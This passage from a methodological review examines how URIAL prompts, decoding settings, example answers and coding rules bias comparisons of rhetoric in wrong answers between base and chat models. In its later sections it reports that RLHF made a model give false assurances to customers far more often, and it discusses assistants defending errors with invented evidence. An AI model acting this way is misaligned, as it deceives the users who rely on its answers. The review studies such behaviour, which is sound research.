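Lin and colleagues compared the first four methods on just-eval-instruct, a collection of 1,000 instructions from existing tests. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to the other 200, which ask for something harmful or try to provoke it. For the pretrained Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the results were:

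| Method | Average of six scores | Depth | Engagement | Safety | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot template | 2.90 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Plain examples | 3.18 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.72 | 3.62 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 157 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.33 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Chat model | 4.47 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 247 |

Without the safety scores, the averages are 4.03 for retrieved examples, 4.34 for URIAL and 4.36 for the chat model. URIAL's lead over retrieval falls by about half, and the chat model's lead over URIAL almost disappears. URIAL's high safety score is unsurprising, since one of its three examples is a refusal. A study of factual questions can mostly ignore the safety score.

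Answer length matters more for such a study. Plain examples improved the average over the bare template but cut the answers to little more than half the length, and the chat model wrote nearly three times as much as the base model with plain examples. In a comparison of these two, the extra length alone would give the chat model more tactics per answer.

With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than tuning. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL against 4.44 for the instruction-tuned version, and Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 against 4.67 for the chat model. Human annotators who compared 100 pairs of answers also favored URIAL, but in both cases they called more than 70% of the pairs a tie.

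Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, got worse results for URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Each of the nine base models they tested with URIAL had a lower average score than the corresponding official assistant from the same developer. On first answers alone, URIAL scored higher with two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had also tested. The gap was larger with newer models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 6.95 on first answers with URIAL, while its instruct version scored 8.27.

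Both groups tested Llama-2-7B. With the URIAL prompt, the base model nearly equalled the chat model on just-eval-instruct, but on MT-Bench it scored 5.75 for first answers, against the chat model's 7.14. Whether URIAL appears to make the base model "as good as" the assistant therefore depends on the benchmark.

With URIAL, base models' second answers were much worse than their first. The base version of GPT-4 dropped from 7.96 on first answers to 5.04 on follow-ups, while the assistant made from GPT-4 stayed at about 9. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When they extended the three examples to two exchanges each, Llama-3.1-8B's score for second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral-7B-v0.2's rose only from 5.55 to 5.68. This weakness matters little if a study asks each question once, but it would matter a lot if the study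 also challenged the model's wrong answers to see how it defends them, which is where one might expect the most rhetoric.

Zhao and colleagues also tested URIAL on Mistral-7B-v0.2 with every subset of its three examples, with and without the rules. The rules made little difference to the scores. Each added example tended to raise the score for first answers and lower the score for second answers. Pairing the example answers with the wrong questions hurt performance considerably, so the model uses the content of the examples as well as their layout. This suggests that a researcher who wants a more neutral URIAL should work on the example answers rather than the rules. But the test measured quality, and a rule against fake content could reduce fabrication without changing a quality score much.

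### Decoding settings

The temperature setting controls how often the sampling software picks a less probable token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and a value of 1 means no penalty.

These settings explain much of URIAL's success. Zhao and colleagues ran Mistral-7B-v0.2 at temperature 0 with a repetition penalty of 1.15, the value in URIAL's code (Lin and colleagues give 1.1 in their paper). The base model scored 6.61 for first answers on MT-Bench with no examples in the prompt, and 7.00 with URIAL. When they raised the temperature, the base model without examples deteriorated most. With URIAL, it deteriorated little until the temperature reached 1 with no limit on improbable tokens. The instruction-tuned model performed about equally well throughout, which they attribute to fine-tuning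 changing the probabilities so that even a fairly random choice of tokens gives good text.

The frequency p(m, f) averages over random samples, but temperature 0 gives only one answer per question, so a researcher who wants several answers has to raise the temperature. That degrades the base model's text more than the assistant's, which can affect the count of tactics. An argument that becomes incoherent halfway may lack a tactic it would otherwise have contained, or include an unsupported claim by accident.

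The repetition penalty is worse, because researchers often apply it to only one of the models being compared. Both Lin and colleagues and Ponce and Etchegoyhen penalised repetition in base models to stop them from looping, and did not mention doing so for the tuned models. Some rhetoric depends on repetition, such as returning to the same invented study three times or beginning several sentences with the same words. A penalty makes this less likely whatever the model has learned. The effect of a penalty of 1.1 may be small, but researchers could easily check by applying the same penalty to the assistant and counting again.

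### How many examples

Lin and colleagues recommend three examples. With eight, Llama-2-7B scored higher on safety (4.97 instead of 4.29) but lower on everything else. Replacing the three examples with three others barely changed Mistral-7B's average score, which went from 4.63 to 4.64. This is only limited evidence that the choice of examples doesn't matter, because the new ones were presumably also in URIAL's style, and the individual scores behind an average can change even when the average barely does.

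Zhao and colleagues later found that more examples can help if they are good. They added randomly chosen examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality instructions with answers. Scores for first answers improved up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off below those of the instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B can take more than 200 examples, but its scores declined slightly beyond 100.

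They got better results by testing 100 SkillMix examples in turn as a fourth example for URIAL and keeping the one that gave the best MT-Bench score. They then repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. The fourth example raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it only to 7.81. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the fourth example improved the MT-Bench score but lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark, from 8.22 to 7.53.

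This kind of search is risky for research on rhetoric because it selects example answers that lead the base model to produce text a judge model, here GPT-4-Turbo, rates highly. Preference training does much the same on a far larger scale, so the base model may already show some of the effect that the researcher hoped to find only in the assistant.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen tried 3, 6, 12 and 24 examples with small and multilingual models, using just-eval-instruct and its translations. They kept two general examples for every one about safety and had GPT-4 write the additional ones. Their averages leave out safety. The figures below show how far each base model under URIAL was behind its instruction-tuned version (a plus sign means that it was ahead):

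| Model and language | 3 examples | Best number tried | Gap at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | −0.76 | 12 | −0.48 |
| EuroLLM 9B, English | −0.02 | 12 | +0.06 |
| EuroLLM 9B, French | −0.32 | 6 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | −1.50 | 6 | −1.34 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, English | −0.31 | 6 | −0.10 |

The best number of examples varied with the model and the language. Twenty-four examples made both small models worse. EuroLLM 1.7B did much worse on everything but safety, probably because the examples no longer fit into its 4,096-token context window. In Spanish, 24 examples also hurt more than they helped with both model families.

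Using the same number of examples for every model doesn't treat the models equally, because twelve examples may work well for one base model and confuse another. On its project page, AI2 recommends URIAL for fair comparisons between base models. Using the same prompt removes one difference between the models, but it can still create a difference in their answers if it suits one model better than another.

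With three examples, EuroLLM 9B was practically level with its instruction-tuned version, while Llama 3.1 8B was far behind its own. Ponce and Etchegoyhen point out that Llama's developers used preference training and EuroLLM's did not. Perhaps a prompt can replace much of what SFT does but less of what preference training does. If so, the gap that remains after good prompting might roughly indicate the effect of preference training. I would not rely heavily on this, because the two families also differ in pretraining data and much else, and Llama-2-7B nearly caught up with a chat model trained with RLHF.

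### Equal quality and equal rhetoric

All these benchmarks score quality. None of them separated wrong answers from right ones and counted the tactics in them. A quality score therefore can't establish that a base model is ready for comparison with an assistant, even if the highest-scoring prompt makes it answer as well as one.

When Lin and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, it wrongly replied, without giving any argument, that the company was still called Facebook, Inc. GPT-4 gave this answer 1 for helpfulness, 5 for clarity, 1 for factuality, 2 for depth and 3 for engagement, an average of 2.4. If the model had added a well-told but fabricated story that the company considered a new name and dropped the idea after customer surveys, GPT-4 might have raised depth to 4 and engagement to 5 (invented scores), which would bring the average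 to 3.2 even though the answer would be just as wrong.

A short, correct and boring answer could also average 3.2, for example with 4 for helpfulness, 4 for clarity, 5 for factuality, 1 for depth and 2 for engagement. So a base model that makes few errors and states them plainly can score the same as an assistant that makes more errors and embellishes them. Restricting the scores to wrong answers would help, but not enough, because one answer may gain points for depth with an invented survey and another with true but irrelevant facts. These are different rhetorical tactics, but they would get the same score on the benchmark.

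## How the example answers carry their rhetoric into the results

When a base model's prompt contains example answers, the most probable continuation is another answer like them. This is why the examples get the model to answer at all, but it also causes carry-over, where style or tactics from the example answers appear in the model's own. URIAL is more likely to cause carry-over than most prompts, because Lin and colleagues restyled its answers to resemble those of assistants that had already undergone preference training.

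### How an opening word becomes an argument

Suppose a base model is given URIAL's three examples and then asked whether people use only 10% of their brains. One example answer begins with "Hi!" and the other two with "Hello!", so the model will probably start with a greeting. The answer about renewable energy then continues with "Absolutely", which is only polite there because the user asked for a list. If the model copies the word in reply to the yes-or-no question about brains, it has wrongly answered yes, and it will probably defend that answer in the rest of the text.

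Two of the three examples then give a numbered list of detailed points. A model that copies this layout to support a false statement has to make up details or use true ones misleadingly. Its first point might be "Brain scans: Studies show that most regions stay inactive." A coder would mark this as an unverified claim, although none of the example answers mentions a study.

This answer is invented, but it illustrates two kinds of carry-over. A model can copy a tactic from an example, such as an appeal to unnamed experts. It can also copy a structure, a length or a degree of confidence that allows tactics the examples never used. Deleting every tactic from the example answers prevents only the first kind.

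### Where chat models depart from their base models

The token-by-token comparison by Lin and colleagues gives an idea of how few words it takes to change an answer's style. For each token in the chat model's answers, they sorted all possible tokens by the probability that the base model gave them at that point. The chat model's token has a place in this order, its base rank η, which divides the tokens into three groups:

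| Position | Base rank | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | η = 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | η = 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | η > 3 | 7.8% |

Most words that carry knowledge were at unshifted positions. In one answer about a dog breed, the unshifted words included the name "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size. The shifted tokens included stylistic words such as "However", the "1" that starts a list, and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder.

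The figure of 7.8% understates how much of an answer depends on these tokens. Once the chat model has written "Rem", the base model will almost certainly agree on "ember", and perhaps on most of the sentence that follows. All those tokens then count as unshifted, even if the base model would never have started a reminder by itself. A tactic could escape notice in the same way. If the chat model wrote "Studies" where the base model would have written "The", the rest of "Studies have shown that" might be unshifted. The analysis would find one shifted word where a coder would find an appeal to evidence. (Lin and colleagues did not look for tactics, so this is a hypothetical case.)

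*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, a 2025 study of the same kind of token shift, gives an example in which the opening words "To find" significantly changed the style of the whole answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because its experiment inserted words and observed the effect. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but wherever no next token was clearly the most likely, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word. These few words narrowed the base model's range of likely continuations to one typical of chat models. The experiment did not measure rhetoric, and some of the inserted words may have contributed content as well as style.

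Lin and colleagues deliberately put the same kind of words in URIAL's example answers after seeing their token analysis. So a researcher who compares a chat model with a base model under URIAL has already given the base model much of the rhetoric that the comparison is meant to detect.

It is less clear that preference training teaches chat models these words. Lin and colleagues also analysed Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b-Instruct, which had gone through SFT but not RLHF. Shifted tokens were about as rare in these models, and the most frequent ones were similar, so SFT alone seems enough to produce the pattern. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained for mathematics and reasoning, and found that SFT moved the token distribution considerably further from the base model than the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO did. That result may not hold for training on human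 preferences, where judges can reward style directly.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that instruction tuning and RLHF had no statistically significant effect on its measure of stylistic divergence, though they may have an effect that a different measure would detect. The paper explains the divergence as a loop in which headings and lists constrain what comes next, which leads to more headings and lists. Three example answers full of lists could start the same loop in a base model.

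### How readily models copy

*LittleLearner* (2026) tested copying with prompts that used identical arithmetic questions and varied only the style of the worked solutions, from terse equations averaging 99 characters to prose averaging 374. The model, which had already gone through SFT, adjusted the length of its own solutions to match the examples. It beat the baseline without examples only when the examples were in prose, so it could copy a style without getting better at the problems.

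One example may not be enough to change a model's usual style. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, a 2026 study of written feedback, used phi-3-mini, which is an instruct model although one of the paper's captions calls it a "base model". After one example of feedback in a style called "create", the model still tended to write in its usual "analyze" or "evaluate" styles. Further examples gradually raised the share of "create" feedback.

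Pretrained models generally copy more than instruction-tuned ones, according to Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?* They took existing conversations from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and had 16 Gemma and Llama models write one speaker's part. Then they compared each reply with the turn before it. For length, the similarity was

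1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two turns. This gives 1 for equal lengths and 0.5 if one turn is three times as long as the other. In 62.5% of the combinations of model and dataset, the models matched the previous turn's length significantly more closely than the original human replies had. In 79.2%, they reused significantly more of its words. Proper nouns were an exception to the difference between the two kinds of model, since instruction-tuned models repeated those more often.

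If the same holds for example answers, a prompt full of rhetoric would influence the base model more than the assistant. But Blevins and colleagues studied replies to another speaker, and a model may treat a conversation partner's last remark differently from an answer it is supposed to imitate.

*Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, a 2026 study, found much less adaptation. Gemma continued Reddit texts by people of higher and lower socioeconomic status, and giving it 80 words of the original instead of 20 made only a minor difference to how well it matched the writer's style. Perhaps a greeting or a numbered list is easier to copy than the subtler habits of a social group. Rhetorical tactics could be as easy to copy as a greeting or as hard as those habits. None of these studies measured whether models copy confidence, so it is only a guess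 that hedged examples produce hedged answers.

### Example answers attached to the wrong questions

To find out what models take from example answers, Zhao and colleagues changed how URIAL's answers were paired with questions. In some prompts they replaced the correct answers with random ones, either from the same category (another coding answer for a coding question, for instance) or from a different category. The MT-Bench scores for first answers were:

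| Contents of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |

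The answers alone worked almost as well as complete question-and-answer pairs. A base model can apparently pick up how to respond without seeing the questions, which suggests that the example answers serve largely as samples of style. Zhao and colleagues also emphasise that random answers from the same category, which have the wrong content but a suitable style, scored much higher than answers from other categories, where both are wrong.

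That gap doesn't isolate style, however. Code in reply to a request for a poem has an unsuitable style, but it is also more obviously irrelevant than a different poem would be. Examples whose answers had a suitable style but the wrong content were no better than no examples at all. Swapping the answers among URIAL's questions changed only the order of the text, yet Mistral's score fell by almost two points, which is hard to explain by style alone. One possible reason is that the model refused other harmless questions because the refusal in the prompt now followed a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

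We can learn even less about tactics from the experiment. Answers that scored 6.94 and answers that scored 6.99 could contain very different numbers of unsupported claims. A score of 4.13 doesn't mean that carry-over was weak either, since the answers may have been bad because the model copied its unsuitable examples faithfully. With six random answers from other categories as examples instead of three, Mistral's score fell to 1.50, close to the minimum, which would fit this explanation, but Llama's rose to 4.36, which wouldn't.

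### Which features of a restyled answer matter

URIAL's answers differ from plain ones in several ways at once. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) separated some of these features. They took 20 question-and-answer pairs that had already worked well as examples and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in four styles. One style gave the answer three parts (an introduction, a series of steps and a summary), one made it longer, one made its tone more human-like, and one combined all three features.

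To measure the effect of an example answer, they gave a base model a set of 50 questions with and without that example. GPT-4o scored every output, and the difference between the two scores, averaged over the questions, is what Hua and colleagues call the example's value impact. The averages for the 20 examples were:

| Style of the example answer | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
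| Original | +0.77 | +0.19 | −0.56 | +0.34 |
| Three-part | +1.18 | −0.42 | −1.63 | +0.74 |
| Longer | +1.37 | +0.42 | −1.47 | +0.24 |
| Human-like tone | +1.25 | −0.57 | +0.75 | +0.43 |
| All three | +1.26 | +0.74 | +1.32 | +0.96 |

A human-like tone in a single example raised engagement by 1.31 points compared with the original version of the same answer. Longer examples led to deeper answers. Three-part examples led to clearer answers but reduced depth and engagement. The effect of restyling an example therefore depends on the style used, and two prompts that both sound like an assistant could have opposite effects on a particular tactic.

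Every change of style raised the factuality scores, including the change of tone. This is puzzling, because a friendlier example about making coffee can't give a model facts about other subjects. The restyled examples may have helped the base model stay on the question and so use more of the relevant information from its training. Alternatively, the rhetoric may have influenced the judge, GPT-4o, to rate well-presented answers as more accurate than they were. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a judge of this kind can favour certain styles. A study of wrong answers should therefore use an answer key to decide which answers are wrong.

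They then combined restyled examples into sets of three. With three examples in the combined style, Llama-2-7B's answers averaged 303 words, compared with 240 with URIAL. The longer answers left more room for rhetorical tactics.

### Imitating a particular chat model

Nobody seems to have counted tactics in wrong answers under different sets of examples. The closest substitute is Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, which measured length, quality and stance on contested questions. It used ConflictingQA, 434 questions that can be answered yes or no, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The questions were answered by Llama-2-7B, once with only a template and once with URIAL, and by Llama-2-7B-chat.

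In this case, URIAL brought the base model closer to the chat model in tone than in substance. GPT-4 scored the base model's answers 1.78 for engagement with the template and 3.79 with URIAL, and the chat model's answers 3.88, so URIAL closed almost the entire gap. For depth, the scores were 1.49, 3.18 and 4.48, so it closed only a little more than half. The base model's answers averaged 37 words with the template and 203 with URIAL, while the chat model's averaged 412.

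Lake and colleagues also had GPT-4 classify each answer as yes, no, both or other. The base model mostly took one side. After alignment, most answers presented both, and the five answers sampled for each question agreed more often. URIAL also made the base model's stance more consistent. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment combines the views a base model would spread over several answers into one.

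This change would complicate a count of tactics in wrong answers. If a question has a definite answer, a response that presents both sides may be neither right nor wrong according to the answer key. A coder might also mark its qualifications as weasel words. URIAL could encourage such responses, because its example answer about renewable energy ends with the statement that each source "has its own set of advantages and challenges". Lake and colleagues did not test the prompt without this sentence.

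They then tried to make the base model imitate the chat model as closely as possible, using six ways of building the prompt. In five of these, the chat model wrote the example answers. For each question, they compared five answers from the base model with one from the chat model. They measured similarity by reducing the words in each answer to their stems and dividing the number of stems the two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. By this measure, two answers from the chat model itself had an average similarity of 0.36. The results for the base model on ConflictingQA were:

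| Example answers in the prompt | Closest of five answers | Average of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| URIAL's original answers | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Chat model's answers to URIAL's questions | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Chat model's answers to random questions | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Chat model's answers to similar questions | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Chat model's answers that resemble its answer to the test question | 0.27 | 0.23 |
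| Chat model's answers to URIAL's questions, with summaries | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The most useful comparison here is between URIAL's original example answers and the chat model's, because the rules and the questions stayed the same. With the chat model's examples, the base model's average answer grew from 203 to 272 words, depth rose from 3.18 to 3.77, and engagement fell from 3.79 to 3.50. So whoever writes the three example answers can affect every answer in an experiment. The choice of example questions made little difference, since randomly chosen ones did as well as similar ones.

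The chat model's example answers can pass rhetoric from preference training on to the base model, as can the ChatGPT replies that Han retrieved. This is circular if the aim is to measure what that training did. The version with summaries is worse. It places a summary before each example answer, and a summary of the chat model's own reply before the answer to the test question. If that reply was wrong, the base model receives the wrong conclusion and possibly the argument for it.

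Lake and colleagues argue that, with the best of these prompts, the base model's answers are about as similar to the chat model's answers as the chat model's answers are to each other. On ConflictingQA, the similarity scores are 0.31 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. On a set of 50 open-ended questions, they are 0.33 and 0.34. But the base model's scores use only the closest of its five answers, while the chat model's are averages. Averaging both gives 0.25 and 0.36 on ConflictingQA.

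In the same experiment, the answers of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an assistant from a different company, had an average similarity of 0.21 to those of Llama-2-7B-chat. The answers of the Llama base model with URIAL scored 0.20. By this crude measure, URIAL made the base model resemble its own chat version about as much as an unrelated assistant does.

### A gap of 30 points or 5

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model appeals to unnamed experts in 40% of its wrong answers. Its base model does so in 10% of its wrong answers after plain examples and 35% after restyled ones. Training then appears to raise the rate by 30 percentage points or by 5, depending on which examples were in the base model's prompt.

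The 5-point gap can't be treated as the real effect of training with the influence of style removed, because it may also depend on whether the example answers mention experts. If two of the three restyled answers happened to mention them, the base model might appeal to experts in 50% of its wrong answers. The gap would then be −10 points, and training would seem to have reduced the tactic. The 10% rate can't be treated as the base model's natural rate either, because the plain examples may have made its answers too short to mention experts.

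Engagement scores on just-eval-instruct follow a similar pattern. Llama-2-7B scored 1.47 points below its chat version with plain examples, but only 0.05 points below with URIAL.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Restyled examples are a reasonable choice for testing whether a base model can produce a tactic. Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, the model has it. So a base model that supports false statements with invented statistics after a suitable prompt is a counterexample to the claim that preference training taught a model to do this. The counterexample is most convincing when the example answers contain no invented statistics, because otherwise the result may show only that the model can follow an example.

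Some effects of training may be harder to reproduce with a prompt. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and aligned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial. A good defence of a wrong answer needs some style and some reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after RLHF, and a prompt that easily adds appeals to experts might do little to make the arguments more consistent.

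The objection to restyled examples is that being able to produce a tactic doesn't determine how often a model will use it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways. In their model, a system with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

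σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is again the logistic function and a controls how steeply the probability rises. More capability therefore never hurts. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get a band in which success is likely. One of the propensities they measure is the tendency to answer questions without knowing the answer, which obviously affects how many wrong answers a model gives.

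Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions for their tests so that a lack of ability would not hide a model's tendencies. Research on rhetoric in wrong answers can't easily do that, because it needs questions that the models get wrong. If a base model rarely cites studies in its errors, it may have little tendency to cite them, or it may be too weak to build an argument in which a citation would fit.

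The number of samples can also blur the distinction. If a base model appeals to experts in 10% of its answers, and its samples are independent, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the researcher kept the most suitable of the five, the base model would look almost the same as a chat model that appeals to experts in 40% of single answers. The closest-of-five scores that Lake and colleagues report are suited to showing that a base model can sometimes write like its chat version, but not to estimating how often it does.

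One argument for restyled examples is that they hold style constant, and so isolate any rhetoric that training added beyond an assistant's usual manner. That is legitimate to measure, but it leaves out part of training's effect. If preference training makes answers longer and more confident, and this leads to more unsupported claims, then training caused those claims too. Examples that make the base model equally long-winded and confident remove those claims from the gap. In the invented case, 5 points might be a fair estimate of what training adds to a model that already sounds like an assistant, but it would be a poor estimate of everything training did to the model's rhetoric.

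In the notation used for tactic frequency, a capability claim about a base model m₀ requires only that p(m₀, f) be substantial for at least one prompt format f. A claim about its tendency concerns an average over formats:

Σ w(f) · p(m₀, f)

where the weights w(f) add up to 1 and represent how often the model meets each format. For a chat model the weights are fairly easy to choose, since most users reach it through its chat template. A base model has no comparable usual format. Whoever calls 10% or 35% its tendency to appeal to experts has chosen the weights by choosing the prompt.

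## How exclusions, answer length and coding errors change the counts

Even with a fixed prompt, a researcher has to turn raw text into a percentage. A person or script must decide where each answer ends, whether it counts as an answer, whether it is wrong, and whether it contains the tactic being measured. Each decision can change the counts for a base model and an assistant by different amounts, creating a gap even if the two models argue in the same way.

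### Where the answer ends

In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics questions in a plain-text prompt with the labels "User" and "Assistant". In one question, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The model correctly worked out that she sold 72 altogether, then opened a new turn, made up a question about an odd function and answered that too.

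The scoring software was designed for a single answer. The model reasoned until it wrote "The final answer is:" and then gave its answer. If it reached 512 tokens without writing these words, the software added them for the model to complete. Qwen had not written them after the sum about clips, so it presumably completed them with the answer to its own question. It scored 8.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about 84% after reinforcement learning, which also trained it to keep to the format. Some of that gain may be better mathematics, but when Butt and colleagues drew 32 samples per question from the model without this training, at least one was right for 95.1% of the questions.

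Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, but it had learned to take turns in its own chat template, and the plain labels apparently weren't enough to make it stop. So run-on text can appear in assistant outputs as well as base model outputs.

Run-on text raises a count of tactics because it gives the coder more text in which to find them. Suppose a tactic appears in 20% of a model's answers, and every output continues with a made-up second question and an answer that also has a 20% chance of containing the tactic, independently of the first. A coder who reads the whole output will mark 36% of outputs (1 − 0.8²) instead of 20%.

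A stop rule prevents this if it matches what the model writes. In the clips example, Qwen labelled its new turn "Human" although the prompt had used "User", so a rule that looked only for "User:" would have missed it. A rule can also stop the model too early. Stopping at the first blank line could reduce an answer in URIAL's style to a greeting and an opening sentence. A limit of 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, would leave most short answers whole but cut a 400-word answer in half. It is safer to save the complete output, cut it afterwards by the same rule for both models, and have a person check a sample of the cuts.

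### Outputs that don't answer the question

To choose a template for each base model, Liu and colleagues tested how often it attempted an answer when given the bare question, the conversation template or Qwen's own mathematics template. They kept whichever produced the highest share of attempts. They state that the Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer to 100% of bare questions, but they plot the other shares without giving figures, so the test shows that the template matters but gives only a rough idea of how much.

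The test also required its judge, GPT-4o-mini, to accept any output that tried to answer, "regardless of how complete or accurate" the answer was. An output that answered and then ran on into another question could pass, so an answer rate of 100% doesn't mean every output is usable.

For a different measurement in the same paper, Liu and colleagues gave the judge a stricter rule that grouped responses without logical reasoning with off-topic ones. That rule would seriously distort the results of a study of rhetoric. For example, the SFT model of Wen and colleagues sometimes supported wrong answers with irrelevant, made-up claims or contradicted itself. A strict judge would exclude many of those answers as invalid, and the remaining ones would make the model look more coherent than it was.

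Even a sensible validity rule can select unusual answers. Suppose half of a base model's wrong answers are short, and 5% of these appeal to experts. The other half are long, and 45% of these do, so the overall rate is 25%. Long answers have more chances to wander off, and a script that discards any output with irrelevant text keeps 90% of the short ones but only 30% of the long ones. Among the answers that remain, the rate is

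(0.9 × 5% + 0.3 × 45%) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 15%

If an assistant has the same habits but none of its answers are excluded, training will seem to have added 10 percentage points. Cutting off the irrelevant part of an output and keeping the answer before it would avoid most of this bias.

Some outputs contain no recoverable answer, but researchers can calculate how much excluding them could change the rate. Suppose a base model gives 200 valid wrong answers, 60 of which contain the tactic, and another 100 outputs that never address the question. The observed rate is 30%. If all 100 failures would otherwise have been wrong answers, the rate for the full 300 could be anywhere from 20%, if none contained the tactic, to 53%, if all did. These are extreme cases, but anyone interpreting a 10-point gap would still need a reason to believe that the missing answers resemble the others. Sampling again until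 the model answers keeps more questions in the count, but it still favours the kinds of answer the model is more likely to complete.

Exclusions can remove assistant outputs too. On the questions from Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, gave more responses without the required format than the base model did. Chat models also refuse some questions. If an assistant declines to discuss a conspiracy theory that the base model defends at length, dropping refusals removes that question from the assistant's counts but not the base model's. Lake and colleagues counted off-topic responses and non-answers under the category "other". A study of tactics could do the same, and report the shares of refusals and failures next to each tactic frequency.

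### Different questions, different mistakes

DeepSeek-R1-Zero correctly answered most of the questions its base model had got wrong, so its remaining errors are not a random sample of the earlier ones. For both models, wrong answers were about two-thirds longer than right ones, averaging 1,039 characters against 621 for the base model and 8,206 against 4,965 for the trained model. Liu and colleagues suspect that harder questions need longer reasoning and also cause more errors. If so, a better model's errors will tend to come from questions that call for long answers anyway.

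The subject of the question can matter as well as its difficulty. Suppose two models both appeal to experts in 40% of their wrong answers about health and 10% of their wrong answers about history. The base model gives 80 wrong answers about health and 20 about history, while the assistant gives 20 about health and 80 about history. Both models use the tactic equally often within each subject, but their overall rates are 34% and 16%, which makes it look as if training roughly halved its use.

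One remedy, which Wen and colleagues used for their acceptance rates, is to compare rhetoric only on the questions that both models get wrong. This excludes the errors that training introduced, which can be most of the trained model's errors. In the simulated shop of Liang and colleagues, RLHF raised Llama-3-8b's rate of false assurance about unspecified features from 20.9% to 84.5%. If each version had answered every case once, the two could have shared this error in at most 20.9% of cases, so the comparison would leave out at least three-quarters of the trained model's false assurances.

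Two models can also get the same question wrong in different ways. When asked how much of their brains people use, one model may answer 10% and the other 50%. The 10% answer is a familiar myth, so it is easier to support with supposed experts. When a study draws several answers per question, it should also average within each question before averaging across questions. Otherwise, a question with nine wrong answers from the base model and one from the assistant counts nine times as much for the base model as for the assistant.

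Another remedy is to weight the question types equally for both models:

Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(m, f)

Here pₖ is the tactic frequency among wrong answers to questions of type k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. With equal weights for health and history, both models in the example have a rate of 25%. This comparison estimates how the rhetoric would differ if both models' errors had the same mix of subjects, and it includes errors that only one model made. It balances only the question types that have been defined, so the base model's health errors may still come from easy questions and the assistant's from hard ones. A type with very few errors also gives an unstable rate, and a large weight can magnify that instability.

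The researcher can also choose a wrong answer and have both models defend it, either by asking for an argument or by supplying an opening such as "People use only 10% of their brains because". Both models then argue for the same conclusion, and every question yields a comparison unless the assistant refuses or corrects the claim. This method also measures how models defend assigned errors, which may differ from how they defend their own.

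Liang and colleagues devised an index that gives a reason to take the difference seriously. They asked the model directly whether a product had a feature and used the probability p of "yes" as an estimate of its belief. They then recorded y as 1 if the model told the customer that the product had the feature and 0 if it did not. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y. It is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs (or consistently contradict them) and near 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than losing track of it.

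A trained model may assign a low probability to many of its own wrong answers, and an earlier model may do so less often. Assigning both models a wrong answer to defend can hide this difference, because either may then be arguing for a claim to which it assigns a low probability. Researchers could first ask each model the question without assigning an answer, then analyse separately the cases in which it gives that same wrong answer.

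### Longer answers contain more of everything

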